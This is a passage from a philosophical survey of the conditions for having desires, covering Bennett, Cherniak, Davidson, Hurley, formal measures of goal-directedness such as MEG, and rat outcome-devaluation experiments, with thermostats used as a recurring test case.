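Bennett describes a thermostat that "does what it can" to keep a room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Its switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. This rule explains everything the supposed desire did, without referring to 68 degrees, so the thermostat fails the test for having a desire.

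A chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly seems a better candidate than a thermostat. We naturally say that it wants to eat the fly and thinks that this is how to do it. Bennett thought that if biologists found a fairly simple connection between where the fly is and where the tongue goes, most people would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" and stop talking about what the chameleon thinks and wants. He took this reaction as evidence for the unity condition.

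An animal may run, climb, dig, swim or keep perfectly still, depending on what it sees, hears and smells. On each of these occasions, it has evidence that some behavior would get it food, and it behaves that way. It is hard to believe that any rule about muscles and stimuli would pick out just these occasions. Knowing that the animal wants food also lets us predict that it will go after a rabbit, even when we don't know how it will do so. Physiology doesn't offer this kind of prediction.

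The philosopher Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs and desires when scientists discover the mechanism behind its behaviour. That would be odd, since a discovery shouldn't change what a chameleon wants. Bennett replied that if a single mechanism is behind the behaviour, the chameleon never had the desire, whether or not anyone knows about the mechanism.

Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still want flies. Bennett thought this objection failed to distinguish two cases. If the creature always makes the same movement in response to the same stimulus, he saw little reason to credit it with thoughts and wants, and said he would think worse of his theory if the theory did so. But a creature that makes the same movement in response to many different signs that a fly is near does seem to be pursuing a goal,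 and it also meets the unity condition. So varied evidence is enough to meet the condition, although Bennett usually illustrates it with varied means as well. Varied means alone would not be enough, because an animal that always received the same stimulus would need magic to make whichever movement would work that day.

The condition also comes in degrees. Bennett ruled out beliefs and desires where a single mechanism is at work, accepted them where thousands are, and called many of the cases in between "so-so". In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* he added that some things may still not meet the condition to any degree. He also insisted that he wasn't separating animals from machines, since a machine could pass the test if its behaviour were complicated in the right way.

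McCarthy noticed that thermostats measure temperature in different ways, some with metal strips, so the beliefs and goal he ascribed to them are more constant across all possible thermostats than any mechanism is. This doesn't show that a thermostat meets the unity condition, which concerns the behaviour of one system. The goal picks out only the function that different thermostats share. Sundials and wristwatches also share a function, telling the time, but nobody concludes from this that they want to tell it.

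Bennett's condition requires varied behaviour, which might be possible without intelligence. The examples do suggest intelligence, because an animal that can tell from a smell, a sound or a track how to reach food is doing some means-ends reasoning. But a creature with thousands of separate inborn reflexes, each of which happened to lead to food in its own circumstances, might meet the condition without predicting or learning anything. One could object that such a creature never *thinks* that a movement will get it food, as the second step requires. In that case, the requirement that it have beliefs excludes the creature, and variety in behaviour is only a sign of belief.

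### What the thermostat lacks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat the thermostat as the beginning of a continuum. In *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of artificial intelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call behaviour "wantlike" if it steers towards a particular outcome. A rock rolling downhill doesn't do this, but if it kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines, we would start to say it was behaving as if it wanted to reach the bottom. A thermostat does something a little like that when it restores the temperature, whether an open window or a cold night has lowered it.

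On their account, a thermostat doesn't predict what will happen, search through possible actions for one that leads to the preferred result, or learn from how things turn out. Suppose it is set to heat the house whenever the reading is below 70°F, and its thermometer sticks at 67. The heater will keep running, the reading will never rise, and nothing in the thermostat will register that this is strange. A person in the same position would soon suspect the thermometer, because she would expect the heater to raise the reading.

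An engineer expected the heater to warm the house and built the thermostat for that reason, but the thermostat has no such expectation. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against confusing a machine's aims with those of its builders. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, searched for good moves. Its builders sought scientific fame and promotion at IBM, but Deep Blue didn't want them to be famous. Dretske excluded thermostats on similar grounds.

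Yudkowsky and Soares think that behaviour becomes more wantlike as a system gains these abilities, and that it can gain them gradually. They compare a spider with a beaver. A spider may have fifty thousand neurons for everything it does, so its web-building probably follows fairly fixed instructions. A beaver may be able to treat a leak as something to stop by whatever means work, and to look for a different kind of twig if the first ones are rotten and break. They admit that they are not beaver experts and that this is speculation. They argue from evolution that the change is gradual. Brains use a lot of energy, so if a little planning were useless below the human level, mice would still have brains the size of a spider's.

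This is a good reason to think that planning comes in degrees, but it doesn't follow that wanting does, or that a thermostat wants something to a very small degree. Water heats up gradually but boils at a particular temperature. Someone could accept the whole account of spiders and beavers and still hold that desire begins when an animal first predicts the results of its actions. Yudkowsky and Soares don't argue against such a threshold. They are interested in how well a system steers towards results, and the word "wantlike" is enough for that purpose.

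### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers have tried to replace these judgments with a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, wanted to work out from a system's behaviour how likely it is to be an agent. They compared two kinds of explanation. One describes the system as a device, by a rule that says which output follows each input. The other describes it as an agent, by a goal and the actions that would best achieve it. The method tests how well each kind of explanation predicts what the system did. If neither has a head start, Bayes' rule gives

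probability of an agent = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent explanations together gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the probability that the device explanations gave to it. One way to combine the explanations is to give simpler ones more weight, halving the weight for every extra bit that it takes to write an explanation down.

A stone is a device on this test. Someone who says it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola when thrown, and it is easier to use Newton's laws. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, plays well without looking ahead. Describing the network as a device means listing a vast number of apparently arbitrary values, so it is much simpler to say that it wants to win. A system can therefore count as an agent on this test without planning, as long as a goal is the shortest way to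 describe what it does.

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the "knife edge", because the rule "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". Suppose these are the only two explanations, they predict its behaviour equally well, and the rule takes two bits more to write down. The goal then has four times the weight of the rule, so there is an 80% probability that the thermostat is an agent. If the goal is two bits longer instead, the probability is 20%. A change in the language of the descriptions could easily reverse such a small difference. Watching the thermostat for longer wouldn't settle the question, because both explanations would still predict the same behaviour.

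For more complicated behaviour the evidence can be clearer. Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a simulated grid that contained four coloured balloons. The method compared two explanations of the triangle's path. It could be a device that reacted only to what was in front of it and to its own last move, for instance by following the walls, or an agent heading for one of the balloons. Some paths fitted the first explanation better and some the second. They present the result as a *subjective* probability, since it depends on which explanations the observer considers and how plausible each seemed at the start. This dependence on the observer is closer to Dennett's position in 1971 than to the one he illustrated with the Martians.

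MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also started from Dennett, but they measured an amount of goal-directedness instead of a probability. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

To calculate it, one needs to know how something with that goal would behave. It might not behave perfectly, since agents often fail to get what they want. So MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that is possible, from the worst to the best. For each level they take the pattern of behaviour that achieves just that much success and is otherwise as random as it can be. They then choose whichever pattern best predicts what the system does. In symbols,

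MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log (1/n) ) ]

Here *m* is one of these patterns, and *m*(*d* | *s*) is the probability it gives to decision *d* in situation *s*. There are *n* options, so random guessing gives each one a probability of 1/*n*. The sum covers all decisions, and E means the average over what the system actually does. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits.

Take a thermostat that makes one decision, to have the heat on or off, and suppose that a wrong decision is equally bad whether the room is cold or warm. Each pattern *m* then simply makes the right decision with some fixed probability. For a faultless thermostat the best pattern is the one that is always right. It gives every decision a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0. A random guess gives it a probability of 1/2, whose logarithm is −1. The score is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit, the maximum for a single choice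 between two options. For a thermostat that errs a tenth of the time, the best pattern is right with probability 0.9, and the score is

0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 + 1 ≈ 0.53 bits

The same calculation gives scores for some less ordinary thermostats.

| Thermostat | Right decisions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 100% | 1 bit |
| Errs a tenth of the time | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Jammed on, in a house that is too cold nine-tenths of the time | 90% | 0.53 bits |
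| Jammed on, in a house that is too cold half the time | 50% | 0 bits |
| Wired backwards, so that it heats only warm rooms | 0% | 1 bit |

If desire is goal-directedness in this sense, the possession threshold is practically zero, because a system with no intelligence can get the top score. But the other rows make it hard to read the score as an amount of desire. The thermostat wired backwards gets full marks for pursuing warmth because the measure reflects how unlikely a result is to be an accident, and always being wrong by accident is as unlikely as always being right. MacDermott and colleagues noticed this and suggested that such scores could be made negative.

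The maximum score also depends on the number of decisions and the number of options for each. A thermostat that chooses the right one of two settings every minute scores 60 bits in an hour, while a chess player who finds the only good move among 32 scores at most 5 bits for it. But the thermostat presumably doesn't want warmth twelve times as much as the player wants to win. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal rather than acting at random, and the thermostat's higher score makes sense on that interpretation. So do their results from a small simulation, in which an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they made the goal larger, and so easier to reach, even an agent that acted perfectly scored lower for pursuing it, because success was less surprising.

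However, MEG compares the goal only with random action, which is a weak alternative. People who doubt that thermostats have desires think that a simple mechanical rule, not chance, explains the switching. A score of 1 bit is therefore compatible with the view that the thermostat wants nothing. Bennett's condition does compare the goal with a rule of that kind, and the thermostat fails it. The method of Orseau and colleagues also makes this comparison, but it gives no clear result.

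The score also depends on which goals are tested. A thermostat affects people's comfort only through the temperature. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases a system scores at least as high for the nearer result, here the temperature, as for the more distant one. They point out that wanting the nearer result as a means can then look just like wanting it for its own sake, so MEG can't show whether something is a system's final goal. At the extreme, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions. A lamp on a timer, for example, would score perfectly for being on at seven o'clock. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would tell us little.

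The jammed thermostat shows another limit of the measure. In the colder house, it gets the same score as a working thermostat that sometimes errs, although it isn't responding to the temperature. One would have to change the weather to tell them apart. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure covers only the conditions in which someone has observed the system. They suggest that changing the system or its surroundings, and observing how its behaviour changes, may help separate true goals from apparent ones.

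Kenton and colleagues (2023) proposed defining agents as systems that would change how they act if they were aware that their actions affected the world differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people do when they discuss humans. Suppose someone connects a thermostat's switch to an air conditioner. When the room gets cold, the switch closes, the room gets colder, and the switch stays closed. The thermostat doesn't adapt, because it has no way of becoming aware of what its switch does. Its designer would adapt by wiring it differently. To count as an agent, a system must be able to take account of what its actions lead to. This ability is close to the beliefs that Smith's theory requires, and it is part of what Bostrom meant by intelligence.

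## How rational must something be to have beliefs and desires at all?

Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what people will do by treating them as rational, but people are often not very rational. They forget appointments, contradict themselves and miss things that follow from what they know. If only a perfectly rational creature could have beliefs and desires, nobody would have any. But if a creature could have them without being rational at all, we couldn't use what it wanted to predict what it would do. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) concluded that anything with beliefs and desires must be rational to some extent, and he expanded the argument into a book of the same title in 1986. If he was right, there is a possession threshold, but it is one of rationality and may not be one of intelligence.

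### Some, but not all

Cherniak's main example comes from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes wants to know where his opponent has hidden a photograph. While she is in the next room, Watson throws in a smoke bomb and shouts "fire". She runs in and takes the photograph from its hiding place, and Holmes sees where it was. He can predict what she will do without knowing anything about her brain, because he knows that she wants to keep the photograph and believes that fire would destroy it.

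The prediction worked because she did what made sense given her beliefs and desires. Cherniak calls a person's action *apparently appropriate* if, according to her beliefs, it would tend to satisfy her desires. Rescuing the photograph was apparently appropriate even though there was no fire. How many of her apparently appropriate actions must a person attempt in order to have beliefs and desires at all?

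On one view, something can have beliefs and desires without being rational at all. Cherniak's example is the theory that a person believes whatever statements she would agree to. On that theory, Holmes's opponent could believe that the house was on fire and that fire destroys photographs, want to keep her photograph, and still have no tendency to fetch it. She wouldn't have to draw any conclusions from her beliefs or avoid contradicting herself. Holmes could predict which statements she would agree to, but almost nothing else.

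If having beliefs required drawing every conclusion that follows from them, Holmes could not credit an opponent who was ever forgetful or careless with any beliefs. Even careful people would fail this standard. Many mathematicians have wanted all their lives to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms of number theory. Nobody had found out when Cherniak was writing, but this wasn't taken to show that mathematicians didn't accept the axioms. He thought that insisting on the ideal standard would mean giving up almost all prediction of what people do, and called it "a sulk because of human finitude".

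Cherniak's general condition is that a creature with a given set of beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that are apparently appropriate.

This requirement is too easy to meet by itself. A creature that moved at random would sometimes drink, as if it wanted water, and sometimes walk away from water, as if it wanted to stay thirsty. Given enough time, it would do something to suit any desires. So Cherniak added that a creature must not attempt too many actions that are inappropriate given its beliefs and desires, though he didn't say how many would be too many.

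### Putting beliefs together

To act on its beliefs, a creature must sometimes combine them. Cherniak imagines a man who believes that it is raining, that the dam above him will break if it rains, and that he will drown if it breaks. He doesn't want to die, but he never concludes that the dam will break, however useful that would be. He might leave on a whim, but his beliefs can't lead him to flee. Cherniak says that if the man never drew useful conclusions about anything, he wouldn't have beliefs at all.

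A believer must therefore make some of the sound inferences that are apparently appropriate. Cherniak divides this inference condition into two requirements:

1. The creature must attempt some sound inferences that would, according to its own beliefs, help it choose what to do.
2. It must succeed in some of these attempts.

Someone who starts from a belief *p* and derives only "*p* and *p*", then "*p* and *p*, and *p*", and so on, fails the first requirement. Every step is valid, but none helps him do anything. Someone who always asks the right questions but never manages to answer one fails the second. For similar reasons, Cherniak thought that a believer must remove some contradictions among its beliefs. If Holmes's opponent could believe both that fire destroys photographs and that it doesn't, and leave the contradiction unresolved, Holmes couldn't tell which belief she would act on.

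None of this requires language. Cherniak usually writes as if beliefs were sentences, but he says that a young child who cannot yet speak can make the necessary inferences. If her beliefs and desires cause her, in the right way, to do something appropriate, he counts her as having concluded that it is a good thing to do. A creature also doesn't have to think about which inferences to make. If it always had to choose its inferences by reasoning, it would also have to choose the inferences in that reasoning, and so on forever. Cherniak supposes that mechanisms that involve no reasoning must do most of the selecting, and that learning or natural selection could produce them.

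He offered these only as necessary conditions. If he is right, a creature must meet them to have beliefs or desires, but meeting them may not be enough.

### Why the standard cannot be very high

It may seem reasonable to require that a believer's beliefs at least be consistent. One way to check is with a truth table, which lists every possible combination of truth and falsity for the statements involved. The beliefs are consistent if they are all true on at least one line. Two independent statements need four lines, three need eight, and each further statement doubles the number.

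In his 1986 book, Cherniak imagined a computer that could check a line in the time light takes to cross a proton, and that had been running for twenty billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe. It could not have finished checking 138 independent beliefs. The arithmetic is roughly as follows:

lines to check = 2¹³⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴¹

lines checked ≈ (6 × 10¹⁷ seconds) / (5 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds per line) ≈ 10⁴¹

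So the computer would be about a third of the way through. A person has far more than 138 beliefs and much less time.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives a 43-digit number for 140 beliefs, but describes it as the number of *pairs* to check. There are only 9,730 pairs, and a computer could check them quickly. Checking pairs is not enough, though, because beliefs can be consistent in pairs and inconsistent together. Any two of the statements "it is raining", "if it rains, the dam will break" and "the dam will not break" are consistent, but all three together are not. Many sets of beliefs can be checked faster than with truth tables, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every set.

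The calculation shows that no finite creature could have beliefs if having them required complete consistency. It doesn't rule out a standard that people could just about reach, such as making every inference that is both feasible and useful. Cherniak agreed that a rational person *ought* to do that. But people sometimes overlook conclusions that are obvious and important to them, and we still credit them with beliefs. So the threshold for having beliefs must be lower than that.

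### How low could it be?

Cherniak admitted that he was more concerned with the upper limit on how rational a believer must be than with the lower limit. He said that a believer must make "some" inferences, but he didn't specify which. He left open whether every believer must be able to make a few obvious ones, such as inferring "the dam will break" from "if it rains, the dam will break" and "it is raining".

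Dennett had asked what could guide the choice of a standard of rationality short of perfection. Cherniak answered that it depends on the creature's psychology. For people, missing an easy inference matters more than missing a hard one, and it matters even more if they have all the relevant beliefs in mind together. Someone who is thinking both that the landlord will be angry if she plays the trumpet and that she is playing the trumpet can hardly fail to see what follows. If she knows both things but hasn't connected them, her failure is easier to understand. This helps us judge people, whom we already know to have beliefs, but it is less helpful for snails, because we would need to know which inferences they find easy when we are still trying to find out whether they make any.

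In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek wants to replace this vague boundary with a sharp one. He suggests that minimally rational believers believe all the *direct* consequences of their beliefs. Someone who believes that tigers and zebras are striped already believes that tigers are striped. But someone who believes that a box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs may not have worked out that it holds 156 eggs. A direct consequence must take no effort to draw, because otherwise a long series of easy steps could add up to a proof that nobody could manage. This boundary separates rational from irrational combinations of beliefs, so it would not by itself show whether a snail has any beliefs.

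The philosopher Stephen Stich was "a bit skeptical" about the lower limit itself, but he did not pursue the point. The argument does have a gap. If a creature's desires would be useless for predicting its behaviour, that limits what observers can do with them, but it doesn't obviously follow that the creature has none. Cherniak can't fill the gap by saying that a thing has desires whenever it is useful to say so, because he wanted beliefs and desires to be real. One of his complaints about the ideal standard was that it had led Dennett to treat them as useful myths.

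He could appeal to a theory of desire instead. If Smith is right that desires are dispositions to act on one's beliefs, a creature without any such disposition has no desires, whether or not anyone is trying to predict it. But the argument would then depend mostly on Smith's theory, which Strawson would reject, since his Weather Watchers want sunshine without ever doing anything about it.

A better argument uses the creature that moves at random. Its behaviour fits a desire for water and a desire to stay thirsty equally well. If its thinking is just as disorganised, it is hard to see what would make it have one desire rather than the other. The problem would lie in the creature and would remain however much an observer knew. Dretske and Schroeder could reply that the creature wants water if getting water reinforces whatever it has just done. Its learning would then determine what it wants,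 but a creature that learned this way would soon stop moving at random.

### Davidson's higher standard

Donald Davidson thought that having desires takes much more than this. In his 1975 essay *Thought and Talk*, he argued that a creature can't have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of another. He counted desires as thoughts because he held that beliefs, desires and similar attitudes come only in large networks.

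In *Rational Animals*, Davidson discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves up a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm thought it natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. But the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and it is unclear whether we should say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree. Davidson held that a creature can't think about a tree unless it has many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. No particular belief on this list is required, but without many beliefs of this kind there would be no reason to say that the creature's thought was about a tree.

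This makes it doubtful that a dog can have *our* thoughts about trees. It doesn't exclude thoughts of the dog's own, since a dog may expect a good deal of trees, for instance that they stay put, smell of other dogs and have cats in them. So the point about networks raises content thresholds more clearly than the possession threshold. Davidson had a further argument against all creatures without language, which goes roughly like this:

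1. A creature can't have desires or any other attitudes unless it has beliefs.
2. It can't have beliefs unless it has the concept of a belief, which includes the idea that a belief can be false.
3. It can't have that concept unless it has language.

Davidson supported the second step by considering surprise. Suppose you think there is a coin in your pocket, reach for it and find nothing. To be surprised, in his sense, you have to notice that things are not as you believed, and you can't do that without some idea of being wrong.

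Murphy, in *Donald Davidson*, illustrates the third step with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. Each comes to respond to the other's scream as it would to the lion. In poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, and the other now has an example of a response that doesn't fit the lion. A lone monkey might make the same error and suffer for it, but nothing would give it the idea that it had been *mistaken*. Davidson called this arrangement of two creatures and one object triangulation. He thought creatures needed both triangulation and communication to get the idea that something can be true regardless of what anyone thinks.

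The second step is the hardest to accept. Malcolm's dog was wrong about where the cat was, and it seems able to make that mistake without being able to think about its own beliefs. Roskies's *Davidson on Believers* adds that "the concept of belief" can mean several things. One is the understanding that somebody else can have a false belief. Hurley's *Making sense of animals* describes a nonverbal test of this. A helper watches someone put a reward in one of two boxes, and then leaves. The boxes change places, and the helper comes back and points to the wrong one. Children over five choose the other box, but children under four generally choose the one the helper points to. If beliefs required this sort of understanding, most three-year-olds would have no beliefs, even though they can say what they want.

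Having the concept of belief could also mean something weaker, namely having some idea of a world that doesn't depend on oneself. It is more plausible that believers need this, but much less clear why they would need language for it. Roskies also considers an intermediate ability, attributing mental states to others, and argues that none of these readings makes all of Davidson's steps true. The steps can all be true only if "the concept of belief" changes its meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

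Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, doubts that Davidson's reasons would show that a thinker must have taken part in triangulation. At most, they imply that it must be *able* to. On this view, a castaway who had never met anyone could still have thoughts if she could have communicated given the chance.

Roskies finds Davidson's position odd for another reason. Davidson thought that we find out what people believe and want by looking for the interpretation that makes the best sense of what they do, and animals do plenty of things that make sense when interpreted this way. But he didn't think that a successful interpretation was always true. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better explanation for a missile's path than that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson thought that this person could be justified in saying so, but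 would still be wrong. Roskies replies that evidence doesn't have to be conclusive to be good. A rash is evidence of Lyme disease, although either can occur without the other. Sensible, predictable behaviour could be evidence of desires in the same way.

### Islands of rationality

Hurley agreed with Davidson that a creature's reasons for acting belong to a connected system and that a creature acting for a reason can be mistaken. She denied that either requires language or full concepts. Her argument was more about perceptions and intentions than about beliefs and desires, but it applies to anything that pursues an end.

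The connected system can be fairly small. An animal that wants food will do different things depending on what it perceives, and if one way of getting the food fails, it may try another. It can also use the same action for different purposes. Hurley thought that this was enough for some of its reasons to be its own. Someone with full concepts can also apply a pattern of reasoning from one subject to any other. Hurley imagined a monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C, and works out that A is dominant over C. The same monkey may be unable to work out that tree A has more fruit than tree C, even if it knows that tree A has more than tree B and tree B has more than tree C. It would then have what she called an island of practical rationality.

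A chimpanzee called Sheba may be a real example. The psychologist Sarah Boysen and her colleagues showed her two dishes of sweets and gave whichever dish she pointed to to another chimpanzee, so she had to point to the smaller amount to get the larger. She kept pointing to the larger amount, although this left her with the smaller one every time. Sheba had already learned the numerals 1 to 4, so the experimenters put numerals in the dishes instead, and she began choosing the smaller numeral straight away. When they used sweets again, she went back to pointing to the larger amount.

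Sheba may have understood the problem all along but been unable to stop herself from pointing at a heap of sweets. If so, the numerals removed a temptation and didn't give her a reason she had lacked. Hurley thought another of Boysen's experiments counted against this. When one dish held sweets and the other a numeral, the temptation to point at the sweets should have been especially strong, but three of the five chimpanzees did as well as they had with two numerals. The other two chose at chance. This is weak evidence, but Hurley said she needed only the possibility that an animal's reasons could be tied to one kind of situation.

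People also have islands of rationality, in that they reason well in some situations but not in similar ones. In a test by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The right cards to turn over to test the rule are the D and the 7. Between 90 and 95 per cent of people, including people trained in logic, choose only the D, or the D and the 3. They do much better when a rule of the same form says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, so that they are looking for cheats. Hurley still accepted that people have concepts, since their language shows that they do. But if people can have reasons that they don't extend to a similar case, it would be unfair to deny that a chimpanzee has reasons because of the same failing.

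It is harder to say whether an animal can make mistakes. Murphy describes a male wasp that tries to mate with an orchid because part of the flower looks like a female wasp. If the wasp was trying to have offspring, it made a mistake, but if it was only trying to copulate, it succeeded. If a man did the same with a plant, we could ask what he believed and which of the two he wanted. Murphy thinks there is no difference between these goals for the wasp, so its behavior is neither a mistake nor a success.

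Hurley raised the same problem about thermostats. A thermostat is slightly flexible, but if it keeps a room at 23 degrees, nothing in the device determines whether it is failing to keep the room at 20 or succeeding at keeping it at 23. She thought that a creature could make real mistakes if its means of control were fairly complicated and flexible and had a purpose that came from their history, such as evolution. Murphy doubts that evolution can provide this for the wasp, because the orchid's deception might sometimes help the species by preventing overpopulation. But philosophers who appeal to biological purposes usually mean the past effects that made a trait spread, not whatever would be useful now. Male wasps mate because earlier males left offspring by mating, so on that view the orchid does fool the wasp. Hurley admitted that she had no conclusive argument, but added that it is no easier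 to explain what makes a *person* count as following one rule badly rather than another rule well.

### Infants, dogs and thermostats

Davidson denied thoughts to dogs, snails and week-old infants, though he said the infant would probably become rational if it lived long enough. He also denied them to missiles, but left open whether anything besides their origin prevents computers from being rational. Hurley thought that many animals act for their own reasons, while plants and thermostats do not. A dog that tries the gate and then digs under the fence would be a good candidate, and an infant would become one once it began to try different ways of getting the same thing. Cherniak explicitly included young children who can't yet speak, and his conditions give no reason to exclude dogs.

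Cherniak's conditions don't exclude thermostats either. If a working thermostat has the beliefs and the goal McCarthy ascribed to it, it does *everything* they make appropriate. It never believes the room is both too cold and too hot, and it never fails to draw a useful conclusion. It therefore meets Cherniak's minimal condition and even the ideal one, which no human can meet. Cherniak could consistently deny that it has beliefs, since he never said his conditions were sufficient. But the example shows that something with very few beliefs and desires can be perfectly rational in his sense without being intelligent.

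Rationality in Cherniak's argument is how well a creature's actions fit its beliefs and desires, while intelligence in Bostrom's sense is skill at connecting means with ends. The two are related, because a creature with thousands of beliefs could hardly choose the useful inferences without some of that skill. But a mathematician has many more beliefs than a dog, and so many more chances to be inconsistent, and could be less rational in this sense while being far more intelligent.

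Other writers use "rational" differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, David Hume meant by reason only a disposition to associate ideas on the basis of past experience, and thought it "incontestable" that animals had it. Roskies suggests that all animals are rational to some degree, because their ancestors could not have survived without achieving goals. She mentions studies in which animals' choices about where to look for food were close to the best possible. Such choices suit the animal's needs, but natural selection could have produced good foraging rules in an animal that does no planning.

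Davidson's standard is much harder to meet, but it isn't a level of intelligence either. If thinkers must actually have communicated, an outstanding planner that had always lived alone would have no desires, while a much less intelligent person who had talked with others would have many. If Montminy is right that the ability to communicate is enough, the planner might have desires, but because of that ability rather than its planning. Hurley doubted that the different aspects of rationality could be compared on a single scale. Sheba reasoned well about numerals and badly about sweets on the same day, and no single level of intelligence would describe both.

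## What must a motivation do in decision-making to count as a desire?

Bostrom's remark about "having" motivations left open what would make a stored goal an agent's own. For example, a robot that carries parcels around a warehouse might have a table in its memory that ranks possible outcomes, with "parcels delivered" at the top and "floor clean" at the bottom. If the program that steers the robot never reads the table, the ranking is not the robot's own, just as the unopened file about world peace was not the vacuum cleaner's.

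To choose an action *because* of the ranking in the table, the robot also needs information about what its actions lead to, for instance that the left aisle leads to the parcels and the right aisle to the mop. It can then take the aisle that leads to whatever it ranks highest. It will change direction if someone reverses the ranking, or if someone swaps the parcels and the mop and updates its information. Reading the table isn't enough. If the steering program turned the robot left whenever the top entry began with the letter F, reversing the ranking would still change what the robot does, but the change would have nothing to do with clean floors.

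So the ranking has to work with something like a belief. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, says the same about animals. An animal does what it thinks will get it what it wants, so neither what it thinks nor what it wants can explain its behaviour alone.

A thermostat meets only half of this requirement. Its setting affects what it does, but it has no information about what flipping its switch causes.

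### Changing what a rat wants

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restate a condition they first proposed in 1990, that we should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on both a belief about what it causes and a desire for the result. Psychologists can test for the desire by changing how much a food is worth to a rat and seeing whether the rat still works for it.

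Natural selection can produce sensible behaviour without planning, so they want experimenters to change an animal's surroundings so that its usual behaviour no longer makes sense.

Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and that pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then arranged for each peck to cancel the food. After a while the pigeon stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

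The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff suggested that an animal in such an experiment might still reasonably believe that approaching food works. Chicks in an earlier experiment had reached a food bowl on about 30% of attempts, which might be often enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson replied that this doesn't explain the cycle. The pigeon started pecking again just after *not* pecking had brought it food, when a belief that pecking brings food should have been weakest.

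The pigeon's behaviour did not meet the condition on belief. Psychologists test for desire with a procedure called outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981) used it with hungry rats in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*.

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind, which came whether they pressed or not.
2. The experimenters gave the rats an aversion by making them ill after eating. In the experimental group the aversion was to the food from the lever, and in the control group it was to the other food.
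3. The rats returned to the lever, but pressing it no longer brought any food.

The rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the control group. Adams and Dickinson ran the experiment twice, first giving the two foods on separate days and then alternating them within each session, and got the same result both times.

The control rats had also developed an aversion, and later tests confirmed that it was about as strong, so the difference in pressing wasn't due to a general effect of having been ill. Pressing brought no food during the test, so the rats couldn't learn then that it led to something unpleasant. They had never pressed the lever and received a food they disliked. They must have remembered which food the lever produced and pressed less because they no longer wanted it.

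The procedure can use fullness instead of illness. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a nutritional drink. Before one test they had 45 minutes to fill up on that flavour, and before another they filled up on a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour the lever used to deliver.

### When pressing becomes a habit

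In 1982 Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing even after the food had lost its value. Psychologists describe such pressing as a habit, and the earlier pressing as a goal-directed action. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains the difference in terms of memory. An animal performs a goal-directed action with the goal in mind and a habit more automatically, although the habit may still get it to the goal. Similarly, a person who has given up sugar may put a spoonful in her tea while talking, and then find that she can't drink it.

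Outcome devaluation shows only whether a particular action depends on wanting its result. It doesn't show that she has no desires, or that she secretly wants sweet tea. A rat that presses a lever out of habit may still want many things, and those desires may guide its other actions.

*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* reports that researchers have repeatedly found that long training can make both animals and people insensitive to an outcome's value. The amount of training needed varies a good deal. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the cage at the start of every trial. After one session, the 13 rats pressed less for a devalued food, but they soon became insensitive to its value.

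*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports a further complication. Rats with 16 training sessions responded to the loss of value and rats with 31 did not, as one would expect. But rats with only two or eight sessions did not respond to it either, and it seems odd to call their behavior a habit after two sessions. Given a choice of two levers, the rats with 16 sessions preferred the one they knew, while the less experienced rats seemed not to distinguish the levers. Perhaps they had learned that pressing levers was worthwhile without learning what this lever produced.

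So a rat can fail the test because it has stopped taking account of the result or because it never learned what the result was. Similarly, Butterfill notes in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that behaviour that isn't purposive includes reflexes, learned responses to signals and some ways of obtaining things, and that these may have no single explanation.

### Two ways of choosing

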